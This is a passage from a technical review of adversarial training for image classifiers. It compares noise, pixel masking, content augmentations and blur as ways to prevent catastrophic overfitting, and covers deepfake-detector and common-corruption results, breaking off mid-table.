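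In a separate test over 200 epochs, Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite pattern. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix reduced robust overfitting, the slow decline late in training, while noise barely affected it. They do not state the training attack, but it was probably multi-step, because plain FGSM would normally have collapsed in such a long run. They argued from both results that each kind of overfitting needs its own kind of augmentation.

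### Masking individual pixels

The clearest counterexample to the idea that only noise works comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*. Their method, FGSM-Mask, sets a random share of an image's pixels to zero and computes the FGSM perturbation at the masked image. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with random crops and flips in every run, and tested the final network with PGD-50-10:

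| Share of pixels masked | New mask at each iteration | One fixed mask per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 47.9% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

As with noise, a minimum amount is needed to prevent the collapse, and more brings no further gain. With random masks covering 10% or 20% of the pixels, robustness collapsed only near the end of training, so stopping earlier could have made these settings look safe.

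The fixed masks are the most informative part of the experiment because they prevent the collapse without adding variety from one epoch to the next, since each image keeps the same gaps throughout training. Li, Liu and colleagues found the same for noise. Starting the attack on each image from one fixed noise pattern gave 45.2% robust accuracy, compared with 45.4% for fresh noise. This is stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues' own comparison for their view that extra variety is not what prevents the collapse.

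Masking also held up under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its success:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 86.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| FGSM with random masks | 82.4% | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| FGSM with random masks and a smooth activation | 81.1% | 49.7% | 46.1% |
| FGSM with stride 2 and a smooth activation | 82.1% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
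| PGD-10 | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% |

The best one-step result, 49.8% under PGD-50-10 and 46.4% under AutoAttack, comes from two changes to the network, without masking. The first layer moves across the image two pixels at a time instead of one (stride 2), and a smooth activation function replaces the usual ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Adding masking to stride 2 alone barely changed the PGD-50-10 score, from 47.2% to 47.3%. Li, Liu and colleagues infer that masking helps only by preventing the collapse.

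Masking worked much less well on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. Keeping training stable required masking 70% of the pixels, and robust accuracy was only 34.4%, compared with 51.2% for GradAlign. RS-FGSM collapsed completely on this network. The evidence on reliability is also thin, because the very small reported spreads, often 0.01 to 0.1 points, come from repeating the evaluation of the last checkpoint. They do not measure how often masked training would collapse with a different random seed.

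### Scattered gaps and solid blocks

It is odd that pixel masking prevents the collapse and Cutout does not, since both delete part of the image. The difference in budget cannot be the whole explanation, because Li, Liu and colleagues also trained at 16/255, with the same network that Zhang and colleagues used. Random masks gave 20.4% robust accuracy and 51.6% clean accuracy there, while plain FGSM gave 0% robust and 77.2% clean. Zhang and colleagues got better results on both measures with noise than Li, Liu and colleagues did with masks, though the training schedules differed.

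One possible explanation is that scattered gaps act like noise. Setting a pixel of value x to zero is the same as adding −x to it, and pixel masking does this independently at each location. On a uniform grey image with pixel values of 128, masking 30% of the pixels gives a root-mean-square change of 128 × √0.3, or about 70 levels, which is much larger than the 9.2 levels from the default noise in N-FGSM at 8/255.

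Masking individual pixels also disturbs more of the network's input than Cutout does. The first layer of PreActResNet-18 processes patches of 3 by 3 pixels. With 30% of the pixels masked, only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of these patches contain no masked pixels. A 16 by 16 Cutout block covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image but leaves about 68% of the patches untouched, with the same fine detail as in plain FGSM training. CutMix similarly leaves natural image content in most patches, and Mixup blends two natural images without adding independent changes at each pixel.

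This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that the collapse in their very small network involved a filter that amplified pixel noise. Scattered gaps would trigger such a filter all over the image, so training would tend to suppress it. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that penalizing the first layer's weights prevented the collapse at 8/255, with 46.9% robust accuracy. But a deep network may collapse in other ways, and none of these studies compared masking and Cutout under the same conditions. A direct test would mask the same share of the image in blocks ranging from single pixels to one large square, and look for the block size at which training begins to collapse.

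### Cropping and flipping

Random crops and flips together do not prevent the collapse. Li, Liu and colleagues applied both, and plain FGSM still ended at 0%. Pan followed the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark, which also includes both, and plain FGSM training collapsed at epochs 19–21 with all three random seeds.

Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, tested flips and crops separately. With flips alone, FGSM training collapsed on both WideResNet-40-2 and ResNet-50. With crops alone, it collapsed on WideResNet-40-2 and also collapsed early on ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 later regained robustness.

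The late recovery is weak evidence that cropping helps. In 2020, Li, Jana and colleagues had already seen networks recover from a collapse, so it can happen by chance. The main ResNet-50 baseline of Tan and colleagues also ended with only 1.5% accuracy under PGD, although their standard set-up includes crops and flips. If cropping reliably led to recovery, that run should have recovered too, unless the flips prevented it.

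### Swapping frequency amplitudes

Tan and colleagues' own method changes the image after the attack. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall. Most of the information about shapes is in the phases. The method computes an ordinary FGSM image, then swaps its amplitudes with those of the clean image. This gives two images, one with attacked amplitudes and clean phases, the other with clean amplitudes and attacked phases. The network trains on one of these in place of the FGSM image.

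On ResNet-50, neither version collapsed:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FGSM images | 90.0% | 97.1% | 1.5% |
| Attacked amplitudes, clean phases | 90.0% | 74.1% | 39.9% |
| Clean amplitudes, attacked phases | 88.2% | 71.8% | 40.7% |

Tan and colleagues think that clean phases help the network learn an image's content, while attacked amplitudes make the network robust. This cannot fully explain why training stays stable, because the version with attacked phases did slightly better under PGD.

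A simpler explanation is that swapping weakens the attack. On an undefended ResNet-18, FGSM images caused an error rate of 34.4%, compared with 22.6% for images with attacked amplitudes and 27.0% for those with attacked phases. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 was enough to delay the collapse. To separate the two explanations, Tan and colleagues would have needed a control trained on equally weak FGSM images without the swap.

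The robustness is also uncertain. Accuracy was more than 30 points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, compared with a gap of about 10 points for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. This large gap suggests that the loss is still quite curved around the images. Tan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which could have found more errors.

The one-step experiments differ in so many ways that they hardly contradict each other:

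| Study | Network | Test budget | Training length | No final collapse | Collapse or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | 30 epochs | noise | Cutout, Mixup, CutMix |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 and 16/255 | 110 epochs | pixel masking | crops with flips, light masking |
| Tan and colleagues | ResNet-50, WideResNet-40-2 | 8/255 | at least 150 epochs | amplitude swapping, crops on ResNet-50 | flips, crops on WideResNet-40-2 |

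The real conflict is over the general claim that only noise prevents the collapse. Pixel masking also prevents it, so the claim is false unless masking counts as a kind of noise. Amplitude swapping is a less convincing counterexample because it also weakens the attack.

### Robust overfitting in multi-step training

Multi-step training rarely collapses, so experiments with it show how content augmentation affects robust overfitting separately from collapse. In the first of these experiments, Rice and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 with PGD at 8/255 and searched for the best strength of each augmentation. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with Mixup, compared with 53.1% when they used neither and stopped early, at a point chosen using held-out images. Weak augmentation did not stop robust accuracy from declining, and strong augmentation made the training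 images too hard for the network to fit.

Peak robust accuracy during training was 53.3% with both Cutout and the standard method, and 53.7% with Mixup. The augmentations therefore preserved robustness for longer without raising its peak by much.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, used a running average of the network's weights to turn this slower decline into higher accuracy. Pan later tested such an average in one-step training. Averaging should help most when the recent versions of the network are all good but make different mistakes. With ordinary cropping, the recent versions are not all good late in training, because robust overfitting makes the later ones worse.

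They trained WideResNet-28-10 with a 10-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack and one additional attack. With crops, averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.66% to 54.44%, while CutMix with averaging reached 57.50%. Without averaging, a CutMix network scored about 52.5%, so CutMix alone brought no gain, much as Rice and colleagues had found for Cutout and Mixup. On a larger network, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07%.

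Rebuffi and colleagues then compared three versions of a network from one CutMix run. The three had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging their predictions would correct some of these errors. Averaging their weights takes far less computation and has nearly the same effect if the network's output changes almost linearly with its weights.

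Cropping is routine, but in these experiments it alone raised robust accuracy by more than 11 points, from 42.27% without any augmentation or averaging. Among the content augmentations, Rebuffi and colleagues saw robust overfitting with Cutout but not with CutMix or Mixup, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported that all three reduced it. With averaging, Mixup improved on crops by only 0.91 points, compared with 3.06 for CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that Mixup's blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while CutMix's pasting preserves it within each piece.

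### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, showed that weight averaging is not essential. They studied two properties of an augmentation. Hardness measures how much it helps an attacker against a fixed, adversarially trained network:

hardness = (robust accuracy on ordinary test images) / (robust accuracy on augmented test images)

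If an augmentation lowers robust accuracy from 50% to 40%, its hardness is 1.25. Diversity is how much the augmentation varies, including how many different transformations it uses and how many places it can apply them.

Harder augmentation reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point, it also raised final robust accuracy but usually lowered clean accuracy. Beyond that point, both accuracies fell. More diverse augmentation of the same hardness generally improved both. For example, Li and Spratling compared Cutout in a random position with Cutout that always removed the same part of the image. Training with the random version led to much less overfitting and higher final robust accuracy.

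With pixel masks in one-step training, by contrast, a fixed mask over 40% of the pixels gave 47.2% and random masks gave 47.9%. Variety therefore helps greatly against robust overfitting but does very little to prevent the collapse, provided the mask is large enough. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that the two problems need different remedies, and it does not depend on their failed baseline.

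Li and Spratling used these findings to design a scheme called IDBH. It combines flips, a more varied form of cropping, changes of colour or shape, and the random removal of a region. They trained PreActResNet-18 with 10-step PGD and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Augmentation | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% |
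| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| IDBH | 50.74% | 49.99% |

AutoAugment is an automatically chosen mixture of changes such as rotations and colour shifts. IDBH finished 1.78 points above the best checkpoint for flips and crops, so it did better than flips and crops could with early stopping. Its clean accuracy was also higher.

The best strength for an augmentation depends on the network. The best Cutout square was 20 by 20 pixels for PreActResNet-18 but only 8 by 8 for a much narrower network, WideResNet-34-1. On the narrower network, AutoAugment lowered the best robust accuracy from 45.11% to 42.62%. An augmentation that doesn't help at one strength on one network may help at another strength or on another network. This is another reason to be cautious about Zhang and colleagues' results for Cutout, Mixup and CutMix.

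### Later work and the missing experiment

Later studies mostly agree that variety matters more than any single transformation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Used alone, only contrast changes improved robustness, and three other transformations made it clearly worse. Including those three in a larger random mixture still helped. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) reports that newer augmentations improved robustness only in combination with classical ones such as flips and rotations.

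Other methods adjust the augmentation to what the network can learn. *AROID* (2023) trains a second model to choose transformations for each image, aiming for high diversity and suitable hardness. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on simple and complex augmentations together, so that the training data still includes images close to the originals. Its computation per image is also close to that of one-step training, because each attack takes only two steps of size ε.

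Work from 2025 and 2026 has not resolved the question for one-step training. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out that methods such as AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of an image, do not explicitly account for adversarial robustness. *ShrimpXNet* (2026) uses both CutMix and FGSM training in a system that classifies shrimp diseases, but this does not show what either contributes. *SORA*'s survey of remedies for catastrophic overfitting concentrates on noise, regularisation and step sizes.

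The most useful missing experiment would combine the two kinds of augmentation in one-step training. In de Jorge and colleagues' long run, N-FGSM still lost about 12 points to robust overfitting. Adding CutMix and weight averaging to that run would show how much of that drop they prevent when noise keeps training stable.

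## Experiments with blurring

Blurring removes fine detail from an image, whereas noise and scattered pixel masks add fine detail unrelated to its content. Researchers have used blur to help models resist attacks, cope with blurred or compressed images, and recognise forgeries made by methods absent from the training data. Most experiments measure only one or two of these aims, and a method that achieves one may fail at the others.

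### Blurring before and after an attack

Take a blur with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 along a row, so that each pixel supplies half of its own new value and each neighbour a quarter, and a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε. If the blur follows the attack, a pixel with +ε has two neighbours with −ε, so its perturbation becomes

½ε − ¼ε − ¼ε = 0

and the attack disappears. A constant perturbation of +ε becomes ½ε + ¼ε + ¼ε = ε, so it passes through unchanged. A pattern of +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε shrinks to half its size.

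If the blur comes before the perturbation, the whole perturbation remains, and the network trains on an image that keeps little of its own fine detail but may contain a lot of fine detail from the attack.

When the blur is a fixed part of the network, an attacker can adapt to it. If g is the gradient of the loss at the blurred image and B is the blur, the gradient at the original image is Bg, because the blur's weights are symmetric (ignoring the image's edges). FGSM therefore uses the perturbation ε · sign(Bg), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of Bg. This sum is smaller than the same sum for g only when nearby values of g have opposite signs, so blur gives little protection against an attack that changes whole regions in the same direction.

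### Resisting attacks

The closest thing to a controlled test of blur followed by FGSM comes from Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They removed the finest detail from CIFAR-10 with a fixed low-pass filter, which keeps only the coarser patterns in an image, and compared training on the original and filtered images:

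| Budget | Images | Robust, FGSM training | Robust, PGD training | Clean, FGSM training | Clean, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | original | 0.0% | 50.6% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| 8/255 | filtered | 47.0% | 49.7% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| 16/255 | original | 0.0% | 29.2% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
| 16/255 | filtered | 0.0% | 28.4% | 78.6% | 66.9% |

At 8/255, the filter kept FGSM training from collapsing. It hardly affected PGD training, so it did not simply make the images easier to classify robustly. The filter was the same for every image, which is further evidence that preventing the collapse does not require variety. At 16/255, FGSM training collapsed despite the filter, whereas N-FGSM reached 27.67% in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments. Noise must therefore do more than stop the network from relying on fine detail.

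In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' explanation of the collapse, a network under attack has to combine simple patterns with more complex ones, which makes its loss more curved. Once the curvature makes FGSM ineffective, the network can go back to relying on the simple patterns alone. To test this, they added a faint pattern to each image that depended on its label. When the pattern was about as strong as the perturbation budget, FGSM training collapsed at 4/255 and 6/255, where it normally succeeds. The filter may work at 8/255 by removing some of the simple patterns. They suggest that patterns that withstand an attack of 8/255 may not withstand one of 16/255, so coarse patterns could cause the collapse at the larger budget.

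Blurring inside the network was less successful. Many image classifiers shrink their intermediate images by keeping only every second value. An alternating pattern of +1, −1, +1, −1 then becomes +1, +1, so fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of preventing aliasing during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With BlurPooling, which blurs before discarding values, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.06%. The paper's own method, which removes all detail too fine for the smaller grid, reached 36.69%.

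One reason may be that blur weakens moderately fine detail, such as the pattern above that shrank by half, without removing it, and the network can amplify what remains. Even removing fine detail completely gave a score well below the 44.36% that de Jorge and colleagues measured for N-FGSM under AutoAttack, though the training schedules differed. It also failed when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried it at 16/255.

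Blur can also be tried as a defence at test time, without changing training. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, tested this on networks that estimate depth from two photographs taken side by side. FGSM with a budget of 0.02 raised the share of pixels that one network, PSMNet, got wrong from 3.27% to 97.33%. Blurring the attacked images over 3 by 3 pixels made the estimates even worse, and blurring clean images also raised the error. These networks had not trained on blurred images and have to match small details between the two photographs, so the blur may have harmed the matching more than it weakened the attack.

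Fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and FGSM images worked much better than blurring images at test time. PSMNet's error fell to 2.74% on the FGSM images made for the original network, and a fresh FGSM attack on the fine-tuned network raised it only to 13.84%. The error on clean images rose by about 0.4 percentage points. The fresh attack was also one-step, so gradient masking remains possible. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto did not train with blur.

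*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that applying light blur or JPEG compression to attacked images slightly improved detectors' performance, but stronger distortion outweighed the gain.

### Adversarial blur in deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector classifies a face in an image or video as real or AI-manipulated. Wang, Guo and Zuo (2021) argue in *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* that forged faces contain fine artefacts that detectors learn easily but that vary between forgery methods. They therefore trained detectors on images in which an attack had blurred such artefacts away.

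The attack gives every pixel its own blur width σ. The new value of a pixel is a weighted average over the 9 by 9 pixels around it, with weights proportional to

exp( −(u² + v²) / 2σ² )

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre. A width of 1 shrinks an alternating pattern along a row to about 1% of its size, but leaves about 73% of a wave that repeats every 8 pixels.

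All the widths start at a shared value, such as 1. The attack blurs the image, computes the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to each width, and takes one step:

σ_adv = σ + ε · ∇σ L

This is like FGSM without the sign function. A pixel whose blur width strongly affects the loss gets a large change, while other pixels keep almost the original width. (For numerical stability, the program adjusts 1/σ instead of σ.)

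A second version replaces the gradient step with a generator, a neural network that takes an image and outputs a map of blur widths. The generator is trained to raise the detector's loss, while the detector is trained to lower it on both original and blurred images. The best version has two generators, one for real faces and one for forgeries, so neither needs to distinguish between the two. Its training takes about as much computation as a three-step gradient attack.

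### Results on unseen forgeries

Wang, Guo and Zuo trained an EfficientNet classifier on lightly compressed videos from FaceForensics++, a collection of real videos and forgeries made by four methods. They trained it on forgeries from only one method, NeuralTextures, and tested it on the other three and on two separate datasets, DFD and Celeb-DF. The scores below are AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random real image, so random guessing would score 50%. The last column averages the five unseen sets.

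| Training | NeuralTextures | Face2Face | Celeb-DF | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.75% | 61.15% | 57.48% | 64.1% |
| Random blur | 98.78% | 61.17% | 58.43% | 64.3% |
| Spatial distortion | 97.83% | 67.44% | 60.05% | 66.5% |
| FGSM | 98.00% | 71.12% | 62.17% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial blur, one gradient step | 98.38% | 72.50% | 63.13% | 69.3% |
| Adversarial blur, two generators | 98.72% | 74.65% | 66.84% | 70.9% |
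| Two-generator blur, then FGSM | 98.40% | 76.13% | 68.45% | 72.3% |

Spatial distortion moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, again in directions that raise the loss. Random blur barely helped, although Wang, Guo and Zuo tuned its strength and frequency on validation data. FGSM alone gained almost 4 points, and one-step adversarial blur gained 1.4 points more than FGSM. Applying FGSM after the two-generator blur gave the best average, so the two attacks seem to help in partly different ways. The best detector still scored only 50.13% on FaceSwap, one of the unseen methods, which is no better than guessing.

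Another network, Xception, gave a less clear ranking. Its unseen averages were 62.1% with standard training, 64.1% with random blur, 64.3% with FGSM and 65.8% with one-step adversarial blur. Nearly all of the gain from random blur came from Face2Face, where the score rose from 60.96% to 70.02%. But random noise and JPEG compression raised that score to almost exactly the same level, so an unusually poor baseline run may explain the gain. Each result is a single figure with no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

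The gains were larger when the detectors trained on all four forgery methods. EfficientNet's score on Celeb-DF rose from 56.87% to 72.69% with the two generators and to 73.46% with FGSM added. Two more specialised detectors gained about 15 points from the generators. That experiment did not include FGSM alone or random blur, so it is unclear how well simpler methods would have done.

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to three did not help. The score on Face2Face fell from 71.12% to 68.05% for FGSM training and from 72.50% to 69.67% for adversarial blur. The paper describes three-step blur as slightly better on DeepFakes and FaceSwap, but it scored lower than one-step blur on both.

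### How much the gradient contributes

Adversarial blur both blurs every image with a width of about 1 and adjusts the width at each pixel to raise the loss. A control with the same fixed blur and no gradient step would separate the two effects, but the experiments did not include one. The random blur is not a close substitute for this control because it was often much stronger, with a variance of up to 30 (a width of about 5.5).

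In a separate experiment on ImageNet, Wang, Guo and Zuo blurred images to fool one classifier, then tested that classifier and others on them. Inception v3 classified 77.21% of clean images correctly, but only 21.48% of images blurred to fool it. On images blurred to fool two other networks, it scored 65.86% and 65.84%. Two other classifiers each scored the same no matter which of the other networks the blur was meant to fool.

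The paper presents this as evidence that the attack transfers between networks. But if the gradient step caused the drop in scores on other networks, different source networks should produce at least slightly different scores. A simpler explanation is that the shared starting blur caused most of that drop, and the gradient step affected only the network it targeted. The gradient step could still matter in adversarial training, where it targets the detector itself.

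### Coping with blurred and compressed images

Wang, Guo and Zuo also trained detectors on uncompressed NeuralTextures videos and tested them on compressed ones. Compression removes fine detail, much as blurring does. These are the AUC scores:

| Training | EfficientNet, light compression | EfficientNet, heavy compression | Xception, light compression | Xception, heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
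| Standard | 66.35% | 56.03% | 65.70% | 55.17% |
| FGSM | 66.49% | 56.42% | 79.47% | 58.74% |
| Spatial distortion | 65.44% | 55.33% | 73.59% | 57.77% |
| Random blur | 77.63% | 59.24% | 78.42% | 57.59% |
| Random JPEG compression | 95.07% | 67.95% | 83.86% | 66.24% |
| Adversarial blur, one gradient step | 92.90% | 60.51% | 90.40% | 59.72% |
| Adversarial blur, two generators | 95.93% | 72.18% | 95.28% | 69.97% |

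FGSM did not help EfficientNet here, though it had helped with unseen forgeries. Random blur gained 11 points under light compression but almost nothing on unseen forgeries. Ordinary JPEG augmentation, which uses no attack, came within a point of the two-generator method on EfficientNet under light compression. The two-generator method also had a smaller advantage over standard training when the training data already covered all the quality levels (90.36% versus 88.81%).

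Random blur and compression had already been a common recipe for detecting AI-generated images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a detector on images from one generator, ProGAN, and tested it on images from 11. They blurred half of the training images with a random width of up to 3, compressed half of them, or did both. The scores are average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for guessing:

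| Augmentation | BigGAN | GauGAN | Super-resolution | Face swaps | Mean of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 67.0% | 93.6% | 98.2% | 90.1% |
| Blur | 82.5% | 74.7% | 53.7% | 95.1% | 84.4% |
| JPEG | 87.8% | 97.5% | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Both, 50% chance each | 88.2% | 98.1% | 63.9% | 66.3% | 90.8% |
| Both, 10% chance each | 84.5% | 89.5% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 92.6% |

Blur alone lowered the mean by almost 6 points. It improved detection of BigGAN and GauGAN images but greatly worsened detection of super-resolution images, which a network has sharpened and which differ from real photographs only in fine detail. This also limits the argument for adversarial blur, because fine artefacts are sometimes the only evidence of a forgery. On blurred or compressed test images, the augmented detectors generally did better than the unaugmented one.

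*Look Closer* (2026) tested this detector, usually called CNNSpot, on images blurred with a width of 1. CNNSpot classified 99.95% of the ProGAN images correctly, but only 49–59% of the images in the sets from newer generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The failures may have more to do with the new generators than with the blur.

In *A New Approach to Improve Learning-based Deepfake Detection in Realistic Conditions*, Lu and Ebrahimi (2022) found larger benefits from a random chain of brightness or contrast changes, blur, noise and JPEG compression. They trained Xception on uncompressed FaceForensics++ videos. The chain raised its AUC on strongly blurred test images from 50.70% to 94.51%, while its AUC on unaltered images fell only from 99.56% to 98.44%. On Celeb-DF, the AUC rose from 50.00% to 73.88%.

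The Celeb-DF result seems to conflict with that of Wang, Guo and Zuo, whose combination of random blur, noise and compression improved EfficientNet's score on Celeb-DF by only about 1 point. But their detector was trained on compressed videos, while Lu and Ebrahimi's baseline was trained only on uncompressed ones. Adding compressed videos to that baseline's training data, without the chain, raised its score to 64.58%. Much of the apparent gain on new forgeries may therefore have come from handling compression better.

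Training on one kind of blur may not help with other processing. *Realism to Deception* (2025) used a bilateral filter, which smooths skin but preserves edges. Fine-tuning a detector on filtered faces raised its AUC on such faces from 57.85% to 89.74%, but only from 21.27% to 24.37% on faces with a stronger form of enhancement. The paper calls this adversarial training, although the method does not use gradients to choose the changes.

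Blur remains a problem for recent detectors. *DailyBench* (2026) reports substantial losses for those that rely on fine local detail, and *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) finds that several leading deepfake detectors deteriorate to a similar degree under blur, compression and resizing.

### Random blur combined with FGSM

To isolate the effect of combining random blur with FGSM, a study would need four otherwise identical training runs: one with neither method, one with random blur alone, one with FGSM alone, and one with both. None of these studies has all four. Wang, Guo and Zuo come closest, with the first three, but their combined run used adversarial blur from generators. They also did not attack the finished detectors, so they measured generalisation and image quality, not resistance to attacks.

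Khan, Artusi and Dai (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Media Detection Using Fused Convolutional Neural Network Predictions*, used random blur and noise in training but FGSM only at test time. Despite this augmentation, FGSM fooled one of their detectors in an example they give, though they report no success rate. Averaging that detector's prediction with those of two others corrected the error, but the attack had not targeted those two.

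In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on FaceForensics++ with the standard augmentation of DeepfakeBench, a toolkit for comparing detectors, and made 20% of the training images FGSM examples with a budget of 9/255. They do not list the operations in the augmentation or train without it, so the results show what FGSM added but not whether blur contributed.

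FGSM training raised the average AUC on clean images from 79.8% to 82.5% for Celeb-DF and lowered it from 95.4% to 94.9% for FaceForensics++. After this training, FGSM fooled each detector on at most 1.4% of attacked FaceForensics++ images, but PGD still fooled four of the five on 52–72%. The attacks were generated using the original detectors, so attacks generated using the retrained ones would probably have succeeded more often. Serrano and colleagues report no catastrophic overfitting, but they base this on clean images, which would not reveal it.

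On Celeb-DF, FGSM training made the detectors better at recognising unfamiliar forgeries but easier to attack. The AUC on clean images improved, while the average success rate of attacks generated using a detector of the same design rose from 53.0% to 66.1%.

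## Mixed training sets and tests on natural corruptions

A network can resist attacks but fail on foggy or badly compressed photographs, or handle fog but have no resistance to attacks. Testing on both attacked and naturally corrupted images helps show whether using an attack and an augmentation in training improves different kinds of robustness or the same kind. Researchers have combined attacks and augmentations by attacking augmented images, and by mixing attacked and randomly corrupted images in one training set.

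### The common-corruptions benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the standard test for ordinary image damage. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
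- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The resulting test set is called ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. Software generates all the corruptions, including the weather effects. Unlike adversarial attacks, the corruptions don't depend on the network being tested, so the benchmark measures average rather than worst-case performance.

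Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities of each ImageNet-C corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, although its error on clean images is only 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Its better score therefore comes from making fewer errors in general, and it loses slightly more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet. On CIFAR-10-C, which has no standard AlexNet baseline, papers usually give the plain average accuracy.

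Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of the 15 corruptions because they want to know how networks handle unseen damage, but they allow other distortions, including uniform noise. Under this rule, N-FGSM training can use its default uniform noise but not Gaussian noise, even though de Jorge and colleagues found the two almost interchangeable. Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, so the average score will overstate how well networks trained with either kind handle unseen damage.

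### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network that makes errors on inputs with random noise should be expected to have adversarial examples too.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose errors around an image all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the Euclidean distance from the image to that boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The classifier makes an error when it exceeds d, which happens with probability

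μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is only 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√n, or 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An error in one noisy copy out of a hundred thus implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer than the noisy copies are.

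The same calculation works for a per-pixel budget. If every colour value influences the classifier equally, a perturbation of length 0.23 changes each value by 0.23/√3,072, which is about 1 level out of 255. The noise in this example has a standard deviation of about 25 levels.

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise strength that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images were close to the formula's prediction. A PGD-trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

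A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives a related limit for any classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This limit concerns attacks that start from noisy images, as in N-FGSM training, and does not prove that an error lies close to the clean image. Resistance to small attacks also does not guarantee accuracy under noise. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists such attacks, but it was 78.2% accurate under strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

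Ford and colleagues also suggest testing on noisy images as a quick check for gradient masking. Several published defences already known to mask gradients did no better on images with Gaussian noise than an undefended network. The check would be much less informative for N-FGSM or NoiseAug, because a network trained on noise should do well on noisy images whether or not it resists attacks.

### Gains on noise and losses on fog

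On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on PGD attacks at 8/255 and one trained on Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.1 for each image. These are accuracies averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Standard | PGD training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
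| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
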